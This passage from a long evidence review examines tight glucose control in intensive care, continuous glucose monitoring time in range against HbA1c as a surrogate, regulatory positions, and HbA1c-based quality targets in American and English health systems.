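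Finfer and colleagues could not say whether the harm came from the lower glucose, the extra insulin, the hypoglycemia or something else. Their trial, like ACCORD, tested a whole treatment strategy rather than glucose alone.

### Did hypoglycemia cause the extra deaths?

*Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients*, published by the NICE-SUGAR investigators in 2012, reports that 23.5% of patients with no hypoglycemia died, compared with 28.5% of those with moderate hypoglycemia (lowest readings between 41 and 70 mg/dL) and 35.4% of those with severe hypoglycemia. Both kinds were more common with tight control. Moderate hypoglycemia affected 2,237 patients in the intensive arm and 477 in the standard arm, and severe hypoglycemia affected 208 and 15, respectively.

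If hypoglycemia caused all the extra risk among the people who had it, the 193 additional patients with severe lows would account for about 23 deaths (193 × 11.9%), and the 1,760 additional patients with moderate lows for about 88 (1,760 × 5.0%). The total of about 111 is more than the 78 extra deaths in the intensive arm, so hypoglycemia could explain the whole excess in NICE-SUGAR. In ACCORD, severe lows could explain only a few of the extra deaths.

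But the supposition is doubtful. Patients who had severe hypoglycemia while not receiving insulin had a particularly high death rate (hazard ratio 3.84), and insulin can't have caused their low glucose. It was probably a sign of a failing liver or overwhelming infection. Severe illness may also explain some of the link between hypoglycemia and death in the other patients, and the 2012 paper states that its data can't prove causation.

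### Why did the first two trials disagree?

The leading explanation is the way patients were fed. Doctors in Leuven gave patients intravenous glucose from the day of admission and soon added parenteral nutrition, which is liquid food given through a vein. This was normal practice at the time, according to *Impact of tight blood glucose control on atrial fibrillation* (De Troy, Gunst and colleagues, 2026). In NICE-SUGAR, patients got 70% of their non-protein calories through the gut and about 19% from parenteral nutrition. Intravenous feeding raises blood glucose in patients whose bodies are resisting insulin, so insulin in Leuven may partly have corrected a problem that the feeding caused. *Delving into the complexities of the interplay* reports that the benefit in Leuven depended on particular groups, including patients who had received intravenous glucose.

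Differences in how the trials measured glucose may also have mattered. The Leuven nurses drew blood from an artery and used an accurate blood-gas analyser. NICE-SUGAR hospitals were told to use arterial samples where possible, but each used its own equipment, including bedside meters. Those meters are less precise, and poor circulation, swelling and anaemia can distort finger-prick readings. Errors matter most when the target is close to dangerously low glucose. If a meter reads 25 mg/dL too high, a patient whose glucose is really 60 appears to be at 85, which is within the intensive target, so the nurse has no reason to cut the insulin. With a target of 140 to 180, a patient who appears to be at 145 because of the same error is really at 120, which is harmless.

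Defenders of tight control also argue that it needs practised nurses, and a single unit committed to the method may well have done better than the 42 hospitals in NICE-SUGAR. The rates of severe hypoglycemia are only weak evidence for this, though. The rate in NICE-SUGAR (6.8%) was slightly higher than in the first Leuven trial and far lower than the 18.7% in the Leuven team's own medical unit.

The standard arms differed too, but by less than their targets suggest. Leuven's standard arm started insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL, but most of its patients never needed insulin, so glucose averaged 153 mg/dL, compared with 145 in NICE-SUGAR. Among the 39% who received insulin, morning glucose averaged 173. The intensive arms were further apart, since NICE-SUGAR's average stayed above its own target range. If the benefit appears only below 110 mg/dL, many NICE-SUGAR patients could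 have missed it. *Outcome benefit of intensive insulin therapy in the critically ill* found the lowest death rates in Leuven patients who averaged less than 110, and linked survival to lower glucose rather than to the insulin dose. However, the sickest patients are also the hardest to bring below 110, so that pattern would appear even if glucose made no difference.

In NICE-SUGAR, 24.5% of patients who came to intensive care from surgery died under tight control, compared with 19.8% under standard control (odds ratio 1.31, 1.07 to 1.61). Tight control appeared more harmful in surgical patients than in medical ones, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The trial showed no sign of the benefit to surgical patients seen in the first Leuven trial, which had so few deaths that chance probably inflated its result.

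### TGC-Fast

The Leuven group designed TGC-Fast to test tight control without the two main problems, early intravenous feeding and hypoglycemia. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* (Gunst, Mebis and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Doctors withheld intravenous feeding from both arms for the first week, and nurses measured glucose in arterial blood with blood-gas analysers for as long as the patient had an arterial line. In the intensive arm, nurses followed the advice of a program called LOGIC-Insulin, which recommended the insulin infusion rate and the time of the next measurement. TGC-Fast is the closest large human trial to the automatic controllers that researchers test in insulin simulators, although people remained in charge of every dose.

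The program succeeded in controlling blood glucose. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, 2023) reports a median morning glucose of 107 mg/dL in the intensive arm, within a target that NICE-SUGAR's patients on average never reached. Severe hypoglycemia affected 47 patients in that arm and 31 in the standard arm, a small difference that chance could explain.

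Tight control did not shorten the time until patients left intensive care alive, which was the primary outcome. The hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04), where a figure above 1 would have meant earlier discharge with tight control. New infections, time on a ventilator and deaths in hospital were also similar. Severe kidney injury and a form of liver dysfunction seemed rarer with tight control, but these were two of eight secondary outcomes, and the differences need confirming in another trial.

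TGC-Fast does not rule out an increase in deaths from tight control. A rough 95% interval for the difference at 90 days, calculated from the published percentages, runs from 0.8 percentage points fewer deaths with tight control to 1.6 points more, or from 8% fewer to 17% more in relative terms. That range includes both no harm and the relative increase of about 10% found in NICE-SUGAR. TGC-Fast does make it very hard to believe that patients fed in the modern way would get a benefit like the one in 2001, when hospital deaths fell by a third.

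The trial also can't show why severe lows were so rare. NICE-SUGAR used a computerised algorithm too, so a computer alone was not enough to prevent them. LOGIC-Insulin may be a better program, but the patients were also less ill, had more accurate glucose measurements, and had milder hyperglycemia to correct because they were not fed intravenously early on. The standard arm's median glucose was only 140 mg/dL, even though insulin was withheld until 215 mg/dL. The review *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* attributes this milder hyperglycemia to modern feeding.

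That fits the feeding explanation for the Leuven result, though TGC-Fast couldn't test it directly because it didn't randomise patients to different kinds of feeding. If the explanation is right, lowering glucose from 150 to 105 saved lives in 2001 but made no difference in 2023 because the high glucose had a different cause in each trial.

### Pooled results

*A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful pooled analysis, using individual patients' records from 20 trials with 14,171 participants. Hospital mortality was 27.3% with intensive control and 26.8% with standard control (risk ratio 1.02, 0.96 to 1.07). Severe hypoglycemia was more than three times as common with intensive control (risk ratio 3.38, 2.99 to 3.83). No subgroup benefited from intensive control.

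The interval for deaths rules out a reduction of more than about 4%. The main weakness is missing data. The investigators of 18 other eligible trials, which had more than half of all participants, did not supply records. The analysis also seems to leave out TGC-Fast, because its death rate is high and only about 10% of patients in TGC-Fast died.

*The optimal glycemic target in critically ill patients* combines 37 trials, including a newer large one, with 27,541 patients in total. Its network meta-analysis compares several target ranges at once, including pairs that no trial compared directly. A target of 144 to 180 mg/dL ranked best for avoiding death and hypoglycemia, while 110 to 144 mg/dL ranked best for avoiding infection and kidney injury. Such rankings can rest on very small differences, and the paper does not establish which of the two ranges is better.

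### What guidelines now advise

Guidelines no longer recommend near-normal glucose as the usual goal. The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) recommends starting insulin when glucose is 180 mg/dL or more on two occasions within 24 hours, then aiming for 140 to 180 in most patients. It allows a target of 110 to 140 for selected patients, such as those having heart surgery, if they can reach it without significant hypoglycemia. Its 2026 edition keeps the starting threshold, according to NEJM Clinician. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) also recommend starting insulin at 180.

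*Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (Honarmand, Sirimaturos and Hirshberg, 2024) advises against aiming for a blood glucose of 80 to 139 mg/dL in adults, to avoid hypoglycemia. It suggests using insulin protocols with explicit decision-support tools, and checking glucose at least hourly while it is unstable.

The evidence for those tools is mostly about glucose levels. The American Diabetes Association cites reviews of randomised trials in which computer assistance in hospitals increased the time patients spent in the target range and lowered their average glucose without causing more hypoglycemia. Such programs are therefore a sensible way to deliver insulin safely, but TGC-Fast shows that improving glucose control does not necessarily improve survival. The association also mentions machine-learning programs, still in development, that predict how much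 insulin a hospital patient will need.

The 180 mg/dL threshold for starting insulin has less direct support than its wide use in guidelines suggests. *Beyond blood glucose targets* (2026), a study of French intensive care units, notes that researchers have not tested when to start insulin separately from the target range. Nurses in the study reported departing from their unit's protocol 25% of the time.

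A single target may also not suit everyone. Someone whose glucose has averaged 210 mg/dL for years might tolerate 180 better than 110, and an HbA1c test on admission can identify such people. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* describes the French CONTROLING trial as a test of this idea. The trial gave each patient in one group a target based on their HbA1c. By 90 days, 32.8% of those patients had died, compared with 30.5% of those given the usual target, a difference that chance could easily explain.

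Some patients now arrive at the hospital wearing their own glucose sensors and automated insulin pumps. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (2026) recommends that hospital patients spend more than 60% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and no time below 70. It grades both goals E, for expert opinion.

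## Is time in range a better stand-in than HbA1c?

Continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) shows how a patient's glucose changes over the day, which HbA1c does not. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells every one, five or fifteen minutes, depending on the model. At five-minute intervals, it takes 288 readings a day, including at night, when people rarely prick their fingers. Two weeks of wear gives about 4,000 readings, so clinics summarise them in a few numbers.

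### What the sensor numbers mean

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time below range is the percentage under 70, and time above range the percentage over 180. Glucose variability usually means the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean. An international panel set the usual targets, which Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, published and the review *Time in range* lists:

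| Patients | Time in range | Time below range | Time above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Over 70% | Under 4% below 70 mg/dL, and under 1% below 54 | Under 25% above 180 |
| Frail patients | Over 50% | Under 1% below 70 | Under 10% above 250 |
| Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | Over 70%, counted from 63 to 140 mg/dL | Under 4% below 63 | Under 25% above 140 |

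For most adults, the targets allow about an hour a day below range and six hours above it. The panel also advised keeping the coefficient of variation at 36% or less.

The glucose management indicator (GMI) turns average sensor glucose into an estimate of HbA1c:

GMI (%) = 3.31 + 0.02392 × mean glucose (mg/dL)

The two patients described earlier both have an average glucose of 154 mg/dL and a GMI of 7.0%. The steady patient has a time in range of 100%, while the one who alternates between 60 and 248 mg/dL has a time in range of 0%, spends half the day below range, and has a coefficient of variation of 61%.

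The GMI doesn't match laboratory HbA1c well at the extremes. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Association of HbA1c and an updated glucose management indicator (uGMI)*, propose a curved formula, 1/(15.36/mean glucose + 0.0425). The two formulas agree at an average of 154 mg/dL, but at 100 mg/dL the usual one gives 5.7% and the new one 5.1%, and at 250 mg/dL the usual one gives 9.3% and the new one 9.6%.

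Time in range has its own weakness, because it doesn't reflect how far a reading is out of range. Someone who spends 30% of the day at 190 and the rest in range has the same time in range as someone who spends that 30% at 350, although their HbA1c would differ a great deal. Time in range also doesn't distinguish highs from lows. If a new insulin moves 10% of a patient's day from above range into range and another 5% from in range to below, time in range improves by five percentage points while the lows get worse. This is why the panel set separate limits for time below range.

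### Eyes and kidneys in type 1 diabetes

The DCCT ended before modern sensors existed, but its participants gave seven finger-prick samples on one day every three months. *Validation of time in range as an outcome measure* (2019) treats the share of those samples between 70 and 180 mg/dL as time in range. For every 10 percentage points less time in range, the rate of retinopathy progression was 64% higher (confidence interval 51 to 78%), and the rate of developing early protein in the urine was 40% higher (25 to 56%).

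In the same data, time in range predicted retinopathy no better than HbA1c did. In the DCCT's finger-prick data, time in range was 52% in the intensive arm and 31% in the standard arm, a gap of 21 points, while HbA1c differed by about two points. Ten points of time in range therefore correspond to about one point of HbA1c. An HbA1c half a point higher went with 37% more retinopathy, so a full point went with 88% more (1.37² = 1.88). Time in range looks like the stronger predictor if 10 points are instead matched to about half a point of HbA1c, which is the ratio that sensor data suggest, according to *Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk*.

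In *Association of Estimated Time-in-Range Capillary Glucose Levels Versus HbA1c*, the DCCT investigators Lachin, Bebu and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this link remains after adjustment for HbA1c and patients' starting characteristics. A time in range 10 points lower was then associated with only 12% more retinopathy (0 to 26%), down from 64%. That is a reduction of about three quarters on the logarithmic scale used for hazard ratios. HbA1c still predicted both outcomes in most of the adjusted analyses, and Lachin and colleagues conclude that it should remain the preferred outcome for studies of complications.

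The comparison was biased towards HbA1c, though. With seven samples in a day, one reading moves that day's time in range by 14 percentage points. None of the samples came from the night, whereas HbA1c also reflects blood sugar overnight. When two measurements carry similar information and one is much noisier, an adjusted analysis will attribute most of the association with outcomes to the less noisy one.

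Boris Kovatchev of the University of Virginia and his colleagues tried to fill the gaps by generating artificial sensor readings for the DCCT's participants, two weeks at a time. Time in range from these "virtual" traces predicted complications about as well as HbA1c did, according to HealthDay's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Can Predict Microvascular Complications in Type 1 Diabetes* (2025). This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because the information about each participant comes from that person's old records. The traces can't include a night-time low that nobody measured.

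Studies with real sensors avoid this problem, but they are small. Shah and colleagues used up to seven years of sensor data from adults with type 1 diabetes, 71 of whom developed retinopathy and 90 of whom did not. They scored each measure by the probability that a person who developed retinopathy had a worse value than a person who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average sensor glucose scored 0.73, HbA1c 0.70 and time in range 0.68. Once the model included their updated GMI, which depends only on average glucose, time in range added nothing. With 161 people, such small differences in score could easily be due to chance, but the study gives no sign that time in range beats average glucose. Some of the researchers work for Abbott, which makes sensors, so they had little reason to play down a sensor measure.

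The largest comparison, the Edinburgh study of 2,721 adults, also favoured average glucose. *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c* finds that typical time in range was 49% in people with retinopathy and 53% in people without it. Variability seemed to matter too, as each extra point in the coefficient of variation was associated with about 6% higher odds of retinopathy, after adjustment for average glucose and years with diabetes. Shah and colleagues found no such link. The Edinburgh study compared people who already had complications with people who didn't, and long-standing diabetes can make glucose less stable, so the study can't show that glucose swings damage the eye.

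Some links between time in range and complications remained after adjustment for HbA1c in a cross-sectional study of 808 people with type 1 diabetes, according to *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c*. The remaining links may have little to do with glucose swings. Sensors aren't affected by the red-cell differences that distort HbA1c, so part of the extra information in time in range is probably a better estimate of average glucose.

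Time below range measures exposure to low blood sugar, and a doctor who took more of it as a sign of higher blindness risk would have the relationship backwards. In the study that supplied Shah and colleagues' data, people who stayed free of retinopathy spent more time below 70 and below 54 mg/dL than people who developed it, as Healio (2024) reports. Their average glucose was lower, which protects the eye but also makes low readings more common.

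### Deaths and complications in type 2 diabetes

*Time in Range and Adverse Outcomes in Type 2 Diabetes* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 observational studies with 35,916 people. Each additional 10 percentage points of time in range was associated with 12% lower odds of death (7 to 18%), 23% lower odds of nerve damage in the limbs, 14% lower odds of artery disease in the legs, and 8% lower odds of retinopathy. The links with amputation and with protein in the urine were not statistically significant.

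Qu and colleagues rate the evidence on deaths as "high" certainty, which is too generous. The evidence comes from three observational studies. They raised the rating for a "large" effect, which they defined as an odds ratio of 0.9 or less, although the grading system they used normally requires risk to halve or double. They also converted hazard ratios to odds ratios, which makes an effect look bigger when the outcome is common. Twenty of the 24 studies they reviewed were cross-sectional, and over half measured glucose for only three days.

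In 20 of the 24 studies the link remained significant after adjustment for HbA1c, which Qu and colleagues take as proof that time in range adds information beyond HbA1c. This conflicts with the result of Lachin and colleagues in type 1 diabetes. The count of significant results doesn't show how much of each link remained after adjustment, and journals are more likely to publish a new measure's successes. Serious illness both disturbs glucose and shortens lives, so it may also explain part of the link, as it may have with severe hypoglycemia in ACCORD. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* cautions that not all studies agree even on the microvascular links.

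For heart disease, the best-known figures come from a later reanalysis, by time in range, of data from DEVOTE, a safety trial of two long-acting insulins. *Time in range (TIR) vs. glycated hemoglobin type A1c (HbA1c)* reports that major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) were 30% less common in people with a time in range above 70%, and 9% less common in those between 50% and 70%, than in people at 50% or less. HbA1c would have predicted a similar difference. By the sensor conversion, times in range of 80% and 40% are about two points of HbA1c apart. At the observational slope of 18% more events per point, that gap gives 28% fewer events (1/1.18² = 0.72).

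None of these studies randomly assigned people to a higher time in range and then counted complications. Close Concerns' conference report *ATTD (Advanced Technologies & Treatments for Diabetes) 2026* (2026) includes a large analysis that linked sensor use to fewer deaths and major adverse cardiovascular events in type 1 diabetes. People who obtain a sensor and keep wearing it tend to be better off and better cared for, so the analysis is weak evidence about the effect of sensors and even weaker evidence about time in range.

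### What regulators accept

The FDA accepts HbA1c as a surrogate for microvascular disease, but not time in range. In its 2023 draft guidance, the agency called time in range "a biomarker that has not been established as a surrogate for a clinical outcome" and concluded that it can't be the primary endpoint for a drug meant to control glucose. Companies may still report it. If a drug has already been shown to improve HbA1c or reduce hypoglycemia, the agency will consider including sensor results in the section of the label that describes the trials.

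Sensors already have a larger role in measuring lows. The draft says they are better than finger pricks at catching lows at night and in people who no longer feel them. It recommends that a company use the same sensor model throughout its trials and choose one that is accurate at low glucose.

FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials*, published in May 2026, is a set of file specifications rather than a step towards accepting time in range. Companies should ideally send one record for every reading, explain the missing ones, and supply the code used to calculate results from the readings. The document leaves companies to define and justify their own sensor endpoints, and it still refers to the 2023 guidance as a draft.

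The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products* (2023), in force since January 2024, is somewhat more favorable to time in range. HbA1c remains the primary endpoint for the main trials, but time in range "could" be a relevant further endpoint, depending on how the drug works. In insulin trials, the agency prefers glucose sensors to seven-point finger-prick profiles. A company that claims a new insulin is superior because it lowers blood-sugar peaks after meals must also show a relevant improvement in another measure, such as time in range, HbA1c or hypoglycemia.

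### Trials of pumps and sensors

Regulators review automated insulin pumps separately, as devices, and time in range has long been the main measure used to judge them. A program in these systems reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin. The main trial of one system, Control-IQ, published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, time in range, the primary outcome, rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 points, or about 2.6 hours a day. HbA1c, a secondary outcome, ended 0.33 points lower with automation. The main trial of the iLet pump, published in 2022, instead used HbA1c as its primary outcome.

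There is a fair argument for treating insulin pumps differently from drugs. A new drug can harm patients in ways unrelated to glucose, as rosiglitazone did, but a pump delivers the same insulin that patients already inject, so it has fewer unknown ways to cause harm. However, a blocked tube can cause ketoacidosis within hours, and those few hours barely change a six-month average of time in range.

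A sensor error can also affect both the treatment and its evaluation, because a pump's program adjusts insulin using the same readings that investigators later use to calculate time in range. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, the program will keep the patient's true glucose 20 mg/dL too low, and the reported time in range will still be excellent. HbA1c provides an independent check, which is a good reason to keep measuring it in these trials.

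CONNECT, a prominent recent sensor trial, reported both HbA1c and time in range. According to Martens (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, it enrolled 283 adults with type 2 diabetes at 22 primary care sites in the United States, all of whom had an HbA1c of 7.5% or more and did not use insulin. Half received a Dexcom sensor, half continued with finger pricks, and both groups had the same number of short visits. After about six months, HbA1c had fallen from 8.8% to 7.2% with the sensor and from 8.7% to 8.0% without it, so it fell 0.9 points more with the sensor. *CGM lowered blood sugar in type 2 diabetes without insulin* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that people with sensors also spent about five more hours a day in range, with no additional low blood sugar.

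Five hours is 21% of a day, which the sensor conversion turns into about one point of HbA1c. The same sum works for FreeDM2, a trial of Abbott's sensor in people with type 2 diabetes on long-acting insulin, which Close Concerns describes:

| Trial | Gain in time in range | HbA1c difference predicted from it | HbA1c difference in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONNECT | 21 points | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| FreeDM2 | About 10 points | 0.5 | 0.6 |
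| Control-IQ | 11 points | 0.55 | 0.33 |

In the two type 2 trials, time in range added almost nothing to what HbA1c had already shown. That is unsurprising in CONNECT, where nobody took insulin and low blood sugar was already uncommon. Time in range may add more in type 1 diabetes, where HbA1c and the sensor results differed more.

CONNECT shows that a sensor can lower glucose in people who don't take insulin. In *CGMs improve glucose control in adults with diabetes not on insulin*, Levin-Scherz (2026) expects employers and insurers to reconsider whom they cover. Part of the effect came from drugs, because doctors added more of them in the sensor group. Dexcom paid for the trial, and Martens, one of the investigators, reports ties to the company. The trial's six months of results can't show whether these patients will have fewer complications.

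### Accept it now, or wait for outcomes?

Those who want regulators to accept time in range now point to the people HbA1c serves badly. *Stakeholders want FDA to consider latest advancements* (Craven, 2023) summarises the comments the FDA received on its draft. The American Diabetes Association objected that HbA1c doesn't capture swings in blood sugar or episodes of low blood sugar. The International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes objected that it is unreliable in people with kidney failure or red-cell disorders. Both groups make a good case, and the American Diabetes Association's more modest request that drug labels include sensor results is also reasonable.

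Kovatchev concedes that no study the size of the DCCT supports sensor measures, but in a statement from UVA Health he calls such a study "prohibitively time-consuming and expensive". On this view, requiring one would mean never replacing HbA1c. Leaving half the participants on worse treatment for years, as the DCCT did, would also be hard to justify now.

People who want outcome evidence first can reply that the two main arguments for time in range conflict. The association says that time in range correlates well with HbA1c, which suggests that the outcome evidence for HbA1c also applies to it. Supporters of time in range also say that it captures what HbA1c misses. A trial gains little by switching unless the two measures disagree, and in that case the evidence for HbA1c doesn't apply. Somebody then has to show that patients do better when time in range improves and HbA1c doesn't. This is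 easier to show for lows, because a severe low is itself a clinical endpoint, but the relevant number is then time below range.

Sensors also differ from one another. According to the Edinburgh study, laboratories have standardised HbA1c internationally, but no such standard exists for sensors. Two drugs tested with different brands of sensor might show different times in range even if patients' blood glucose were the same.

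Breakthrough T1D, a patient charity that supports time in range, funded research on sensors and retinopathy to supply the data that patients, doctors and insurers would need before adopting it as the main measure. The sceptics have the better case on eyes and kidneys, since time in range has not yet predicted complications better than average glucose in type 1 diabetes, and nobody has compared treatments' effects on time in range with their effects on complications across trials. A cheaper test than a new DCCT would be to add two weeks of sensor wear each year, in both arms, to the heart and kidney trials that companies already run with thousands of patients. This would show whether the drugs that raise time in range most also prevent the most harm.

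## What happened when HbA1c became a target for doctors and health systems?

Insurers and governments use HbA1c to compare doctors as well as drugs. They count how many of a clinic's or health plan's patients meet an HbA1c threshold, then publish the figure or base payments on it. A clinic can improve its figure by finding patients who have missed their tests, which probably helps those patients. It can also improve the figure by giving more insulin to a frail 74-year-old whose HbA1c is 8.1%, though this may not help the patient.

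### The American measures

The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) runs HEDIS, the set of quality measures that most US health plans report each year. With the American Diabetes Association, it also ran a voluntary recognition programme for doctors. The programme first counted patients with an HbA1c below 8%, then lowered the threshold to 7% to match the association's guideline, according to Relias Media's *ADA/NCQA issue new diabetes measures*. NCQA approved a below-7% HEDIS measure for use in 2007, according to *Defining and measuring population health quality of outpatient diabetes care in Israel*.

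Early the next year, ACCORD stopped its intensive arm because of the excess deaths. NCQA kept the below-7% measure but narrowed it to a "selected population". NCQA's *Proposed Retirement for HEDIS Comprehensive Diabetes Care (CDC)—Medical Attention for Nephropathy* (2020) lists the exclusions, which cover everyone aged 65 or over and anyone with a past heart attack, heart failure, recent bypass surgery, advanced kidney disease, dementia, blindness or a leg amputation. These exclusions would have left out many of ACCORD's participants.

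NCQA defended the narrower measure in its endorsement application, the National Quality Forum's *HbA1c control for a selected population* (2010). NCQA acknowledged that ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT had raised questions about aggressive control, but wrote that each one-point reduction in HbA1c lowers the risk of eye, nerve and kidney disease by almost 40%. That figure resembles the observational UKPDS estimate and is higher than the trials support. NCQA also classed HbA1c as an "outcome" measure, although it is a surrogate by the FDA-NIH glossary's definition.

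Even with the exclusions, commercial plans reported that an average of only 29% of patients had an HbA1c below 7%, ranging from 4% for a plan at the 10th percentile to 50% for one at the 90th. Differences in care are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Patients with no recorded result counted as failures, so plans with poor access to laboratory data would have looked like plans with poor treatment.

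NCQA removed the below-7% measure for the 2020 measurement year. Two rates remain, according to NCQA's *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes (GSD)*: the share of patients aged 18 to 75 below 8.0%, and the share above 9.0%, where lower is better. Most of the payment schemes with available details reward the above-9% rate. It counts towards Medicare's star ratings of health plans, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *GSD*. *Rural–urban disparities in diabetes quality of care with accountable care organization participation* reports that Medicare's programme for groups of doctors and hospitals consistently rewarded the above-9% rate, but not the below-8% rate, between 2011 and 2018. Oregon also pays only for the above-9% rate, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes* (2025).

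According to NCQA's *HEDIS MY 2024* (2023), plans can report the glucose management indicator (GMI) from a sensor in place of HbA1c starting with the 2024 measurement year. This helps patients whose red cells make HbA1c unreliable, but the two numbers aren't interchangeable near the thresholds. Someone whose glucose averages 225 mg/dL has a GMI of 8.7% but an HbA1c of about 9.5% by the ADAG formula, so they could count as poorly controlled by the laboratory test and not by the sensor. The difference probably comes partly from the older sensors used to develop the ADAG formula.

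### The British payments

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid general practices for meeting clinical targets since 2004. It lowered its tightest HbA1c threshold from 7.5% to 7% in 2009, after ACCORD, and raised it back to 7.5% in 2011. The UK reports HbA1c in millimoles per mole, where 58 is about 7.5% and 75 is about 9%.

Until April 2019, a practice's frail and healthy patients counted towards the same thresholds. Separate indicators then applied to people with moderate or severe frailty, according to *Diabetes*, an indicator page from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. NICE's reasons for the split are that a single target can lead doctors to undertreat healthier patients and overtreat those with complex needs, and that intensive treatment may be dangerous for older people with type 2 diabetes.

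NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the current terms, shown here beside the American measures:

| Measure | Patients | What counts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDIS, United States | Aged 18 to 75 | HbA1c or GMI below 8.0% | Mainly published scores |
| HEDIS, United States | Aged 18 to 75 | HbA1c or GMI above 9.0% (lower is better) | Medicare star ratings and some state payments |
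| England | No moderate or severe frailty | HbA1c of 7.5% or less | Up to 17 points |
| England | Moderate or severe frailty | HbA1c of 9% or less | Up to 10 points |

In England, practices start earning points for the 7.5% HbA1c indicator when 35% of eligible patients meet it, and earn all 17 points at 75%. A practice at 55% earns 8.5. These terms are the same as those listed in Brown (2019), *Quality and Outcomes Framework 2019/20 diabetes indicators for England*. The two HbA1c indicators account for only 27 of the framework's 582 points.

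NHS England calls both thresholds pragmatic choices. It describes 7.5% as the level at which doctors should consider more treatment in type 2 diabetes, and 9% as an upper limit meant to keep frail people from developing symptoms of high glucose. It also says a frail person's individual goal should be lower than 9%. The 7.5% indicator leaves out people on the most treatment they can tolerate and people monitored with fructosamine instead of HbA1c. A practice can also exclude a patient for whom the target isn't appropriate.

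### The argument over thresholds

The best-known criticism was published alongside the ACCORD and ADVANCE results. In *Redefining Quality*, Krumholz and Lee (2008) argued that a trial tests a strategy, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to other ways of reaching the same number. Their main example was torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug that raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, but more patients died on it. They wanted guidelines and quality measures to specify how doctors should reach any target. They also thought a measure of tight glucose control should require evidence that a strategy brings a strong net benefit.

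Lee had supported performance measurement. The medical blogger DB, who had heard him argue for it the year before, admitted to gloating in the post *In which advocates rethink performance indicators*.

A 7% cut-off also treats 7.1% and 13% as equal failures, as Dr Vijan points out in Pharmacy Times' *New approaches to defining and measuring the quality of healthcare*. This gives doctors a reason to concentrate on patients just above the line, who have the least to gain. Based on the UKPDS observational slope, moving a patient from 7.6% to 7.4% would lower microvascular risk by about 9% (0.63^0.2 = 0.91) and earn credit under the English indicator, while moving another from 12% to 8% would lower it by about 84% (0.63^4 = 0.16) and earn none. The slope is probably too steep to be causal, but the second patient would still benefit more even if it were much shallower. The American above-9% measure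 does credit the second patient's improvement, which is a good reason to base payments on that measure.

None of these measures penalises a low HbA1c, so a patient at 5.8% on insulin and a sulfonylurea counts as a success in both countries. *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* argues that health systems should measure overtreatment alongside undertreatment, because reducing one can increase the other. *Care that Matters* reports that HEDIS's sponsor designed the measures to compare health systems, not to improve quality, although US programmes use measures derived from them to set payments.

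England has moved some way toward Krumholz and Lee's proposal, though mostly outside glucose control. For 2026/27, NHS England raised the points for prescribing statins or similar drugs to people with diabetes from 6 to 16. It also introduced a payment for treating one kind of heart failure with four classes of drug, including SGLT2 inhibitors. Both changes reward practices for using drugs that trials have shown to prevent heart attacks or deaths.

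### What the targets changed

When a whole country adopts a target at once, there is no comparison group, so the best available way to measure the effect is to check whether the trend changed when the target arrived. In 2009 Melanie Calvert and colleagues did this for the British framework, using records from 147 general practices. HbA1c had been improving for years before the payments began, and the improvement slowed afterwards. The payments may have slightly increased the odds that a patient with type 2 diabetes was at 7.5% or below (odds ratio 1.05, 1.01 to 1.09), but they did not reduce the number of people above 10%, who were at the highest risk. This fits Vijan's worry, although people above 10% are also the hardest to treat.

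Israel has monitored diabetes care nationally since 2002, using measures similar to NCQA's. Recorded care improved between 2002 and 2010, and better scores were associated with better outcomes. According to the Israeli paper, less smoking or better organised care could explain this, especially since HbA1c had so few years to affect complications. The trend is therefore weak evidence that the targets helped.

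The evidence on harm has the same problem. In 2014 Kasia Lipska and colleagues reported hospital admissions from 1999 to 2011 among Americans on Medicare, the insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Admissions for high glucose fell by 39%, from 114 to 70 per 100,000 person-years, while admissions for hypoglycemia rose by 12%, from 94 to 105. But diabetes also became more common. When the researchers allowed for this, hypoglycemia admissions had fallen by about 10% and high-glucose admissions by 55%, so the risk to an individual patient probably didn't rise. These figures can't show whether it would have fallen further without the targets.

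### Tight control in people with little to gain

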